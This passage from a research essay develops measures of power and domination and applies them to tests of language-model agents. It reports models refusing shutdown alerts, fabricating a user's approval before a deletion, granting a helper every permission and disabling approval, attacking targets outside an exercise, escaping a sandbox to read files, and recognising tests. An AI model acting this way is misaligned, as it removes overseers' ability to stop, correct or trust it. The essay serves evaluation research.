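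The other three measures concern what G could do instead. Li and Dennis's adversarial power is measured from G's current behaviour, so it falls to 0 when G is already doing its worst. Transfer empowerment and the voting index don't depend on G's current behaviour, so they stay the same when G shuts the gate and cannot show whether G is using its power. The voting index comes closest to the right pattern in this table, but it would also be 1 if the gate led to an empty field.

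Adapted wants cause trouble for every measure that uses W's present goals or habits. By Hobbes's standard, a W who wants only room 1 is free even when the gate is shut. Berlin's standard requires a list of options that doesn't shrink with W's wishes. Ordinary empowerment provides one because it ignores goals. For this W, it is 0 bits when the gate is shut and 2 bits when it is open. Ignoring goals led a robot to connect useless switches in an earlier example, but it is an advantage here.

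Most of the measures have difficulty with checks because they treat C as part of G's surroundings and record what C tends to do, which is only indirect evidence about whether anyone can hold G to account. Fixing other agents' policies does, however, answer Dowding's objection fairly well. In the café, each customer's policy is to join in once somebody tells the newcomer to leave, so a single customer can do the newcomer a lot of harm in one step and has high adversarial power. A student who shouts at the professor gets no support, so that student's adversarial power is close to zero. A voting index would count every group of students who might act together as a possible coalition, whether or not any of them expected the others to join in.

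### Combining the measures

Several of these faults disappear if we go back to two earlier measures and calculate them from W's POWER, using a list of goals fixed in advance. The first is the range between G's best and worst behaviour, and the second is the amount withheld (best minus current). Both assume that W replies as well as possible, so W's habits don't affect them.

The range is 3/4 for the idle gatekeeper, for the gate already shut, and for the case where W has come to want only room 1. The amount withheld is 0 for the idle gatekeeper and 3/4 in the other two cases. Both measures are 0 for the storm. They are also 0 for an announcer whom W obeys out of habit, because W could reach every room whatever G called out. If W instead obeyed because G would otherwise attack, G's strategy would lower W's POWER and the range would be positive.

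The combination also detects successful threats. With the toll of 0.3 from the earlier example, W's POWER is 1/4 + 3/4 × 0.7 = 0.775. The amount withheld is therefore 0.225, even though G never has to shut the gate on a W who pays.

The range also reflects Lovett's condition about leaving, as long as the model includes the alternatives. If an identical building stands next door and W loses 0.1 by going there, W loses only 0.1 from a shut gate in three cases out of four, and the range falls from 0.75 to 0.075.

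The combination does not capture why G leaves the gate open. The range is still 3/4 even if a court would fine G heavily for shutting it, because the calculation ignores how G's actions affect G's own reward. The modeller could exclude any action that would lower G's reward by more than some limit. With a fine of 5 and a limit of 1, the range would drop to 0. But a strong dislike of hurting people would have the same effect if the modeller wrote it into G's reward as a loss of 5. On Pettit's view only the fine reduces domination, so the modeller has to separate penalties that others impose from G's own preferences. G must also be unable to get the fine lifted.

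When the gate needs C's agreement and C tosses a coin, the range is 3/8 for G alone but 3/4 for G and C together. An evaluator should report both, because the lower figure fairly describes W's position if C has its own reasons to refuse, and the higher one does if G can bribe or replace C. The figures for influence between voters could help here by measuring how far C's decisions follow W's opinion and how far they follow G's. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* lets designers build a robot that plans as if it might turn hostile. An evaluator could similarly recompute the range assuming that C might come to side with G.

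The range also wrongly counts as dominant the millionaire who could write W a cheque, so the combination still needs a baseline for what W is owed. It also doesn't measure status, so Gädeke's mugger can score as high as an established master over a short enough period. Extending the model over years would partly separate the two, because the mugger's power ends when the victim gets away.

Fixing the list of goals in advance also prevents the measures from showing whether W's preference is a response to G's control. Suppose W had access to all four rooms for years, tried each, and settled on room 1 because it gets the morning sun. If G now shuts the gate, the range and the amount withheld are both 3/4, the same as for the W who gave up on the other rooms because they were never open. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would have to know what W would have wanted if G had behaved differently.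 Asking W may not help, since both would say they are happy in room 1.

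## Using the measures to evaluate language-model agents

Most tests of language-model agents look for power-seeking rather than measure power itself. A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Power-seeking is behaviour that gains it resources, access or freedom from supervision. An agent can gain these without anyone else losing anything, as the woman did when she learned to use more of the machines in her workshop, and most current tests record only the gain.

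### Power in text games

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, consists of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player picks each action from a menu, and labels show which actions bring power or hurt somebody. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, give its formula for the power of a policy π over k playthroughs:

$$\text{Power}(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(E_{\text{watts}} + E_{\text{money}} + E_{\text{wellbeing}} + E_{\text{influence}}\big)(\tau_i)$$

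Each E is a total over all scenes in playthrough $\tau_i$. The terms cover physical energy, money, influence on other characters' well-being, and effects on the social status of the agent or others. The last two involve other people, but the sum combines them with the agent's own gains, so a high score may come from money the agent gained without anyone else losing anything.

A separate score, disutility, measures harm to others by counting the scenes in which the agent lowers another character's well-being. Insults in ten scenes therefore score 10, while ruining someone's livelihood in one scene scores 1. Disutility also leaves out any loss of control that doesn't reduce well-being. If W has given up on the other rooms and G shuts the gate, W is no less happy and the score doesn't change.

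Mujtaba and colleagues ran several agents on ten of the games, with scores scaled so that a player choosing at random gets 100. An agent trained to collect points scored 164 for power and 177 for disutility. When the researchers mixed its choices equally with those of classifiers that steer away from the labelled actions, its power score fell to 96, but its average points fell from 29.7 to 15.6. An agent built on the language model LLaMA 2 scored only 101 for power, but this is poor evidence of restraint. It collected 12.8 points, against 12.0 for random play, so it may have gained little power because it was bad at the games.

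### An administrator with too much access

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, define power-seeking as attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the assigned tasks require. Their benchmark puts a model in charge of a Linux computer in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no outside damage. The model works through ten tasks in a row, with up to 25 turns for each. The tasks can be done honestly, but extra access would help. For example, a model that has to create an account with read-only access to log files might also give itself permanent administrator rights.

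A second language model reads the commands and the agent's stated reasoning, and flags anything beyond the task under five headings: self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, changes to the environment, and concealment. The researchers tested seven models on 2,800 tasks. In some runs they threatened to terminate the model if it passed too few tests, in others they warned that someone would review its work for shortcuts, and in the rest they did both or neither.

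The judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%, and human reviewers upheld 40 of them. After a correction for the judge's errors, the rates ranged from 0 to 5.6% across models. The threat of termination did not raise the average rate. Difficulty mattered more, as models sought power in 8.7% of tasks that took them 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of tasks they finished within five. Grok 4 Fast, the model with no flags, tended to give up early on hard tasks.

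These scores mostly record the access an agent gains. An agent that rewrites a firewall might lock out another administrator, but its score depends on whether the task required the change, not on what the other administrator can still do.

The most direct evidence about human control comes from security alerts that Azarm and colleagues sent during the runs, with an agreed code, telling the model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues count these refusals as resistance to goal modification and leave them out of the power-seeking score, although their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination.

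Transfer empowerment measures this loss of control in bits. Suppose a person either sends the alert or doesn't, and the model never stops without one. If the model always obeyed, the person would have 1 bit of transfer empowerment over whether it stops. At a refusal rate of 40% this falls to about 0.41 bits, and at 65% to about 0.21. Opus had some reason to refuse. It took the alerts for forgeries because they arrived as user messages, and an impostor could stop a model that obeys anyone who has seen the code. But the refusals also deprived the people entitled to stop the model of most of their control over it.

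### What developers report

Developers publish results of their own tests in system cards that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Many of its alignment scores come from an automated audit, in which one language model sets up situations and plays the user, and another scores the transcripts on several dozen scales that go up to 10. Each audited model goes through about 4,100 of these sessions.

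Several of the listed scales cover parts of power-seeking, though none is called that. "Unprompted boundary probing" means testing the limits of a sandbox or of permissions for no reason connected with the task, so it records attempts to gain access. "Approval-gate bypass" means taking an action that requires human approval without getting it, so it records the approver's loss of control over whether the action happens.

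Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing to bypass approval than the earlier Claude Opus 5 but probed its boundaries slightly less. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model is overeager to finish tasks and does not want control for its own sake. The motive helps predict what the model will do next but doesn't affect how much control the approver has lost. In one case during internal use, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model fabricated a quotation of the user giving it. In Coleman's terms, this reduced the user's power to prevent the deletion from 1 to 0. Workarounds of this kind appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored.

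The audit's averages are not suited to finding such rare events. If one session in a thousand went from the bottom of a scale to the top, the average would move by at most 0.01. The judge also scores every transcript on nearly every scale, even when the behaviour could hardly arise, so Anthropic uses the scores mainly to compare models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases one estimate of misaligned behaviour on a replay of 54,218 tasks that staff had given the company's coding agent. The model being tested takes over for the last turn, another model simulates the tools, and a monitor grades the result from 0 to 4. Grade 3 is for misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. The monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times at grade 3 or above, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 73 times.

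In one flagged case, a user had asked for a helper program that would check code every hour. Astra gave the helper every available permission and switched off approval for individual actions. The grade in this case reflects both the helper's gain in access and the user's loss of a veto. But the grade depends on what the user would object to. If an agent helps its user by shutting out someone else, the user may not object, and the grade may not reflect the other person's loss.

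Results also vary widely between tests. An OpenAI evaluation gives models hard or impossible tasks to see whether they go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But when the UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated security exercises with internet access apparently left on by accident, it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet.

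### Estimating empowerment from transcripts

All these tests require someone to list bad behaviour in advance. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) instead estimate an agent's effective empowerment from transcripts of what it did. They want a measure of general capability that needs no list of goals or milestones.

The simplest method is to count how often each action in each state led to each later state. It works poorly on text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe one position but count as two. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, has three steps:

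1. Take many triples from the transcripts, each made up of what the agent observed, what it did next, and something it observed later.
2. Use a pretrained language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same state get similar lists.
3. Use the method with which Myers and colleagues trained assistants to estimate, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely each later observation became once the action was known, and average over all the triples.

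Song and colleagues checked the method on small grids and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. They could compute the true values directly in both, and the estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values. When a language model reworded the grid observations, the counting method's typical error was 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 for EELMA.

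They then compared empowerment with success. In the grid, preventing an agent from reasoning in writing before it acted reduced its empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01, and also reduced its reward. They also tested four models on four sites in WebArena, a set of imitation websites. Empowerment rose with reward on three of the sites, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. On the fourth, a shop where agents had to reason about prices, the two had no clear relationship. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, but simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, had correlations of at most 0.16.

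Some agents had high empowerment scores even though they failed at most of their tasks. Qwen2.5-32B left the imitation of Reddit for outside sites in about 40% of its attempts, and reaching many different pages raised its score. In a customer-service test on retail orders, where no model completed more than 7% of the tasks, smaller models had higher empowerment than larger ones because they invented invalid commands. Each command returned a different error message, so the models' actions strongly affected what they saw next without helping them complete the tasks.

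The test most relevant to safety used a shop's administration page from which the researchers had removed the automatic login. GPT-4o found the username and password on another page and logged in during 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when it typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment cannot be negative, so the method underestimated the average for invalid details by at least 0.094 bits. The gap still suggests that a monitor could detect an agent gaining access without being programmed to look for passwords.

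But this measures an agent's power to act, not its power over another agent. If an intruder logged in and then changed the password, the owner would be locked out, but the intruder's score would not reflect that. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not capture influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions.

### A measurement of power over others

To find out what another person has lost, an evaluator has to measure that person's control. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* describes a manager's AI assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and popular times, so the rest of the team struggles to arrange its own work. Suppose an office has two meeting rooms and ten time slots a day, and a colleague of the manager needs a room once a day. The evaluator could measure the colleague's control in a copy of the booking system.

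1. Name the affected party. Here it is the colleague, not the manager. If there are several colleagues, measure each one separately, because an average can hide a person who has lost everything.
2. List her actions and the outcomes. She can ask for any of the ten slots, and she ends up with one of 20 combinations of slot and room.
3. Choose a reference policy and a horizon. The reference could be an assistant that books only the meetings the manager asks for, and the measured loss will depend on this choice. The horizon is how long to wait before recording the outcome. An assistant that reserves all of next month's rooms does no visible harm today.
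4. Reset and repeat. Before each run, restore the same calendar and pick the colleague's request at random. Then let the assistant work, and record where she ends up. Do this many times with the assistant under test and as many times with the reference.
5. Estimate the change. Calculate the mutual information between her request and the outcome for each assistant, and subtract.

With the reference assistant, she always gets the slot she asks for, in one room or the other, so the mutual information between her request and the outcome is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Suppose the assistant under test keeps moving her meeting to suit the manager, so that she ends up in a random slot and room whatever she asked for. The mutual information is then 0, and she has lost all 3.32 bits. She might still end up in any of the 20 combinations of slot and room, so a measure of which outcomes are possible would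 show no loss. This is why *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* ties the measure to the bystander's own actions.

The requests have to be random because a simulated colleague who always asked for nine o'clock would have 0 bits of control with either assistant. The outcome has to be the entry in the calendar, not the message she receives. If the assistant turned down every request with a note that repeated the slot she wanted, the ten notes would all differ and she would appear to have 3.32 bits of control. The error messages in the retail test inflated the smaller models' scores in the same way.

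This procedure shows what the assistant does by default, but a dominant agent may not use its power. To measure the power it holds, the evaluator can add runs in which the assistant is told to help the colleague as much as possible, and others in which it is told to obstruct her. The gap between the two sets of results is the range between the assistant's best and worst behaviour. A well-trained model may refuse to obstruct her, which would make the range look too small. Developers can avoid this by using a version of the model without safeguards. Anthropic has already used such a version of an earlier model to play the investigator in its audit.

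### Too few runs hide a loss

The simplest estimate of mutual information treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. With few runs, it indicates connections that don't exist. If the colleague asked for each slot once and happened to get ten different outcomes, each request would seem to determine its outcome, and the estimate would be 3.32 bits even if the assistant had ignored her.

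For N runs, the average error in bits is approximately

$$\frac{K_{AS} - K_A - K_S + 1}{2N\ln 2}$$

where $K_A$ is the number of possible requests, $K_S$ the number of possible outcomes, and $K_{AS}$ the number of combinations of the two that can occur. When the assistant ignores her, all 10 × 20 = 200 combinations can occur, so the top of the fraction is 200 − 10 − 20 + 1 = 171. The estimate is then too high by about 1.2 bits after 100 runs and about 0.01 bits after 10,000. When she always gets her slot, only 20 combinations can occur, the top of the fraction is −9, and the estimate is slightly too low.

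| Runs per assistant | Estimate with the reference (true value 3.32) | Estimate when ignored (true value 0) | Estimated loss (true value 3.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.26 | 1.24 | 2.02 |
| 1,000 | 3.32 | 0.13 | 3.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.32 | 0.01 | 3.31 |

The error is largest where the colleague has the least control, so the errors do not cancel when the evaluator subtracts one estimate from the other. A small experiment therefore makes a controlling assistant look less controlling than it is.

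A common check is to shuffle the outcomes at random among the requests and calculate the mutual information again. Any information that remains after shuffling must be due to chance. In this example, shuffling gives about 1.2 bits for both assistants. This correctly shows that the colleague has no control over the assistant that ignores her. But subtracting 1.2 bits from both estimates leaves the difference between them at about 2 bits, so shuffling does not correct the estimated loss.

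Merging outcomes that make no difference to her reduces the error. If she doesn't care which room she gets, the evaluator can record only the slot, which roughly halves the error after 100 runs. A longer horizon greatly increases the number of runs needed. If she makes one of ten requests on each of three days, there are 1,000 possible sequences. With 20 outcomes, it would take about 137,000 runs to bring the error below 0.1 bits when the assistant ignores her, compared with about 1,200 for a single request. A language-model agent may need minutes and many steps for each run, so this quickly becomes impractical. EELMA can learn from fewer examples because it treats similar texts alike, but its errors are harder to predict. An error of 0.1 bits would matter, since its WebArena estimates for the three OpenAI models were only between about 0.36 and 0.71 bits.

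Giving the simulated colleague a goal and measuring how often she reaches it takes less effort than estimating mutual information. Suppose she wants one particular slot each day, drawn at random. She gets it every time with the reference assistant and a tenth of the time with the assistant that ignores her. After 100 runs, the estimate of the lower success rate is unbiased and has a standard error of only three percentage points. This measure is W's POWER with one goal per slot. Someone has to choose the goals, but doing so also lets them specify which losses matter. A sensible evaluator would use success rates for most of the testing and keep mutual information for cases where nobody knows what the affected person might want.

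### Simulated people and open-ended actions

Evaluators can't ask a real colleague to book the same room 10,000 times, so a program has to take her place. A script that asks once and accepts the answer takes little compute and is repeatable, but like the bystanders in the grids, it never adapts to the assistant. A language model can play her more flexibly, but the measured loss then depends partly on how that model behaves. Evaluators can vary the simulated person, from one who gives in at once to one who argues, and report how much the result changes. A few runs with real people can show which version behaves most like them.

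How a simulation answers the agent also matters. In the AI Security Institute's exercises, Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A sandbox in which a simulated user promptly says yes or no would not reveal this behaviour. Simulated tools can also be unconvincing. OpenAI had a model compare each replayed transcript with the original and pick the real one. It picked the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

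A booking system has a short list of requests, but a person at a command line can type anything. One solution is to list what the affected person needs to be able to do, and treat all the ways of doing each thing as one action. An administrator might need to log in, read the logs, restore a backup, remove a user and stop the agent. The evaluator should write this list before seeing any results, since adding dozens of trivial abilities would make a serious loss look small, just as dividing room 1 into marked spots did. Records of what administrators do are a good source, but they leave out emergency actions that people rarely need, so the list should include stopping the agent even if nobody has ever had to do it.

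### Models that recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Even after OpenAI removed the cases in which either model showed this awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer grade 3 flags. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it recognised the test, but a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found signs of awareness in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Given this high level of awareness and the short time for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction.

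Measures of power held are less exposed to this problem than measures of power used. An assistant's ability to delete the colleague's bookings depends mainly on its permissions and skill, and an evaluator can establish the permissions without the model's cooperation. *AuthorityLens* took this approach, scoring coding agents on which outcomes each configuration allowed. Such a score gives an upper limit on the damage an agent's permissions allow, which the model cannot lower by behaving well during the test, but it does not show whether the agent would delete anything. The limit holds only if the evaluator has found every route around the permissions. For example, one of Anthropic's testing partners had a sandbox that let the model send code to an outside compiler, and in one of thousands of trials Fable 5.1 used this to read files it should not have been able to reach.

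### Checking the numbers against people's judgement

It is natural to start with scripted assistants whose correct scores are known. One that grants every request should give the colleague 3.32 bits, and one that ignores her should give 0. If the procedure gets these wrong, its results for a language model mean little. Azarm and colleagues ran a similar check by telling a model outright to gain privileges and resist termination. Their judge flagged all 40 of these runs, which shows that it can detect blatant power-seeking, but it may still miss subtle cases.

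For realistic runs, human reviewers could read pairs of transcripts, without seeing the scores, and say in which one the colleague had more control. If the measure ranked a pair differently from most reviewers, the evaluator would need to find out whether the reviewers had missed something or the measure was flawed. Language models could then judge the remaining pairs, as long as people checked a random sample of their verdicts.

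That sample has to include cases the judge did not flag. In *SysAdmin*, reviewers checked some of the 2,749 unflagged tasks, agreed with the judge on every one they checked, and assumed that the rest were harmless too. If the judge had missed power-seeking in 1% of the unflagged tasks, there would have been about 27 cases in addition to the 40 confirmed ones. To be 95% confident that the judge missed power-seeking in less than 1% of them, reviewers would have to check about 300 unflagged tasks picked at random and find no power-seeking.

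Reviewers also need to know whether they are judging motives or effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest power-seeking rate in *SysAdmin*, largely because it kept starting tasks before anyone had assigned them. Azarm and colleagues regard much of this as confusion and think the rate would have been lower if they had separated out such hallucinations. That correction would be reasonable in a study of what models are inclined to do. But a measure of power over others should count confused actions in full, because a colleague whose password the agent changes is locked out whether or not the agent was confused.
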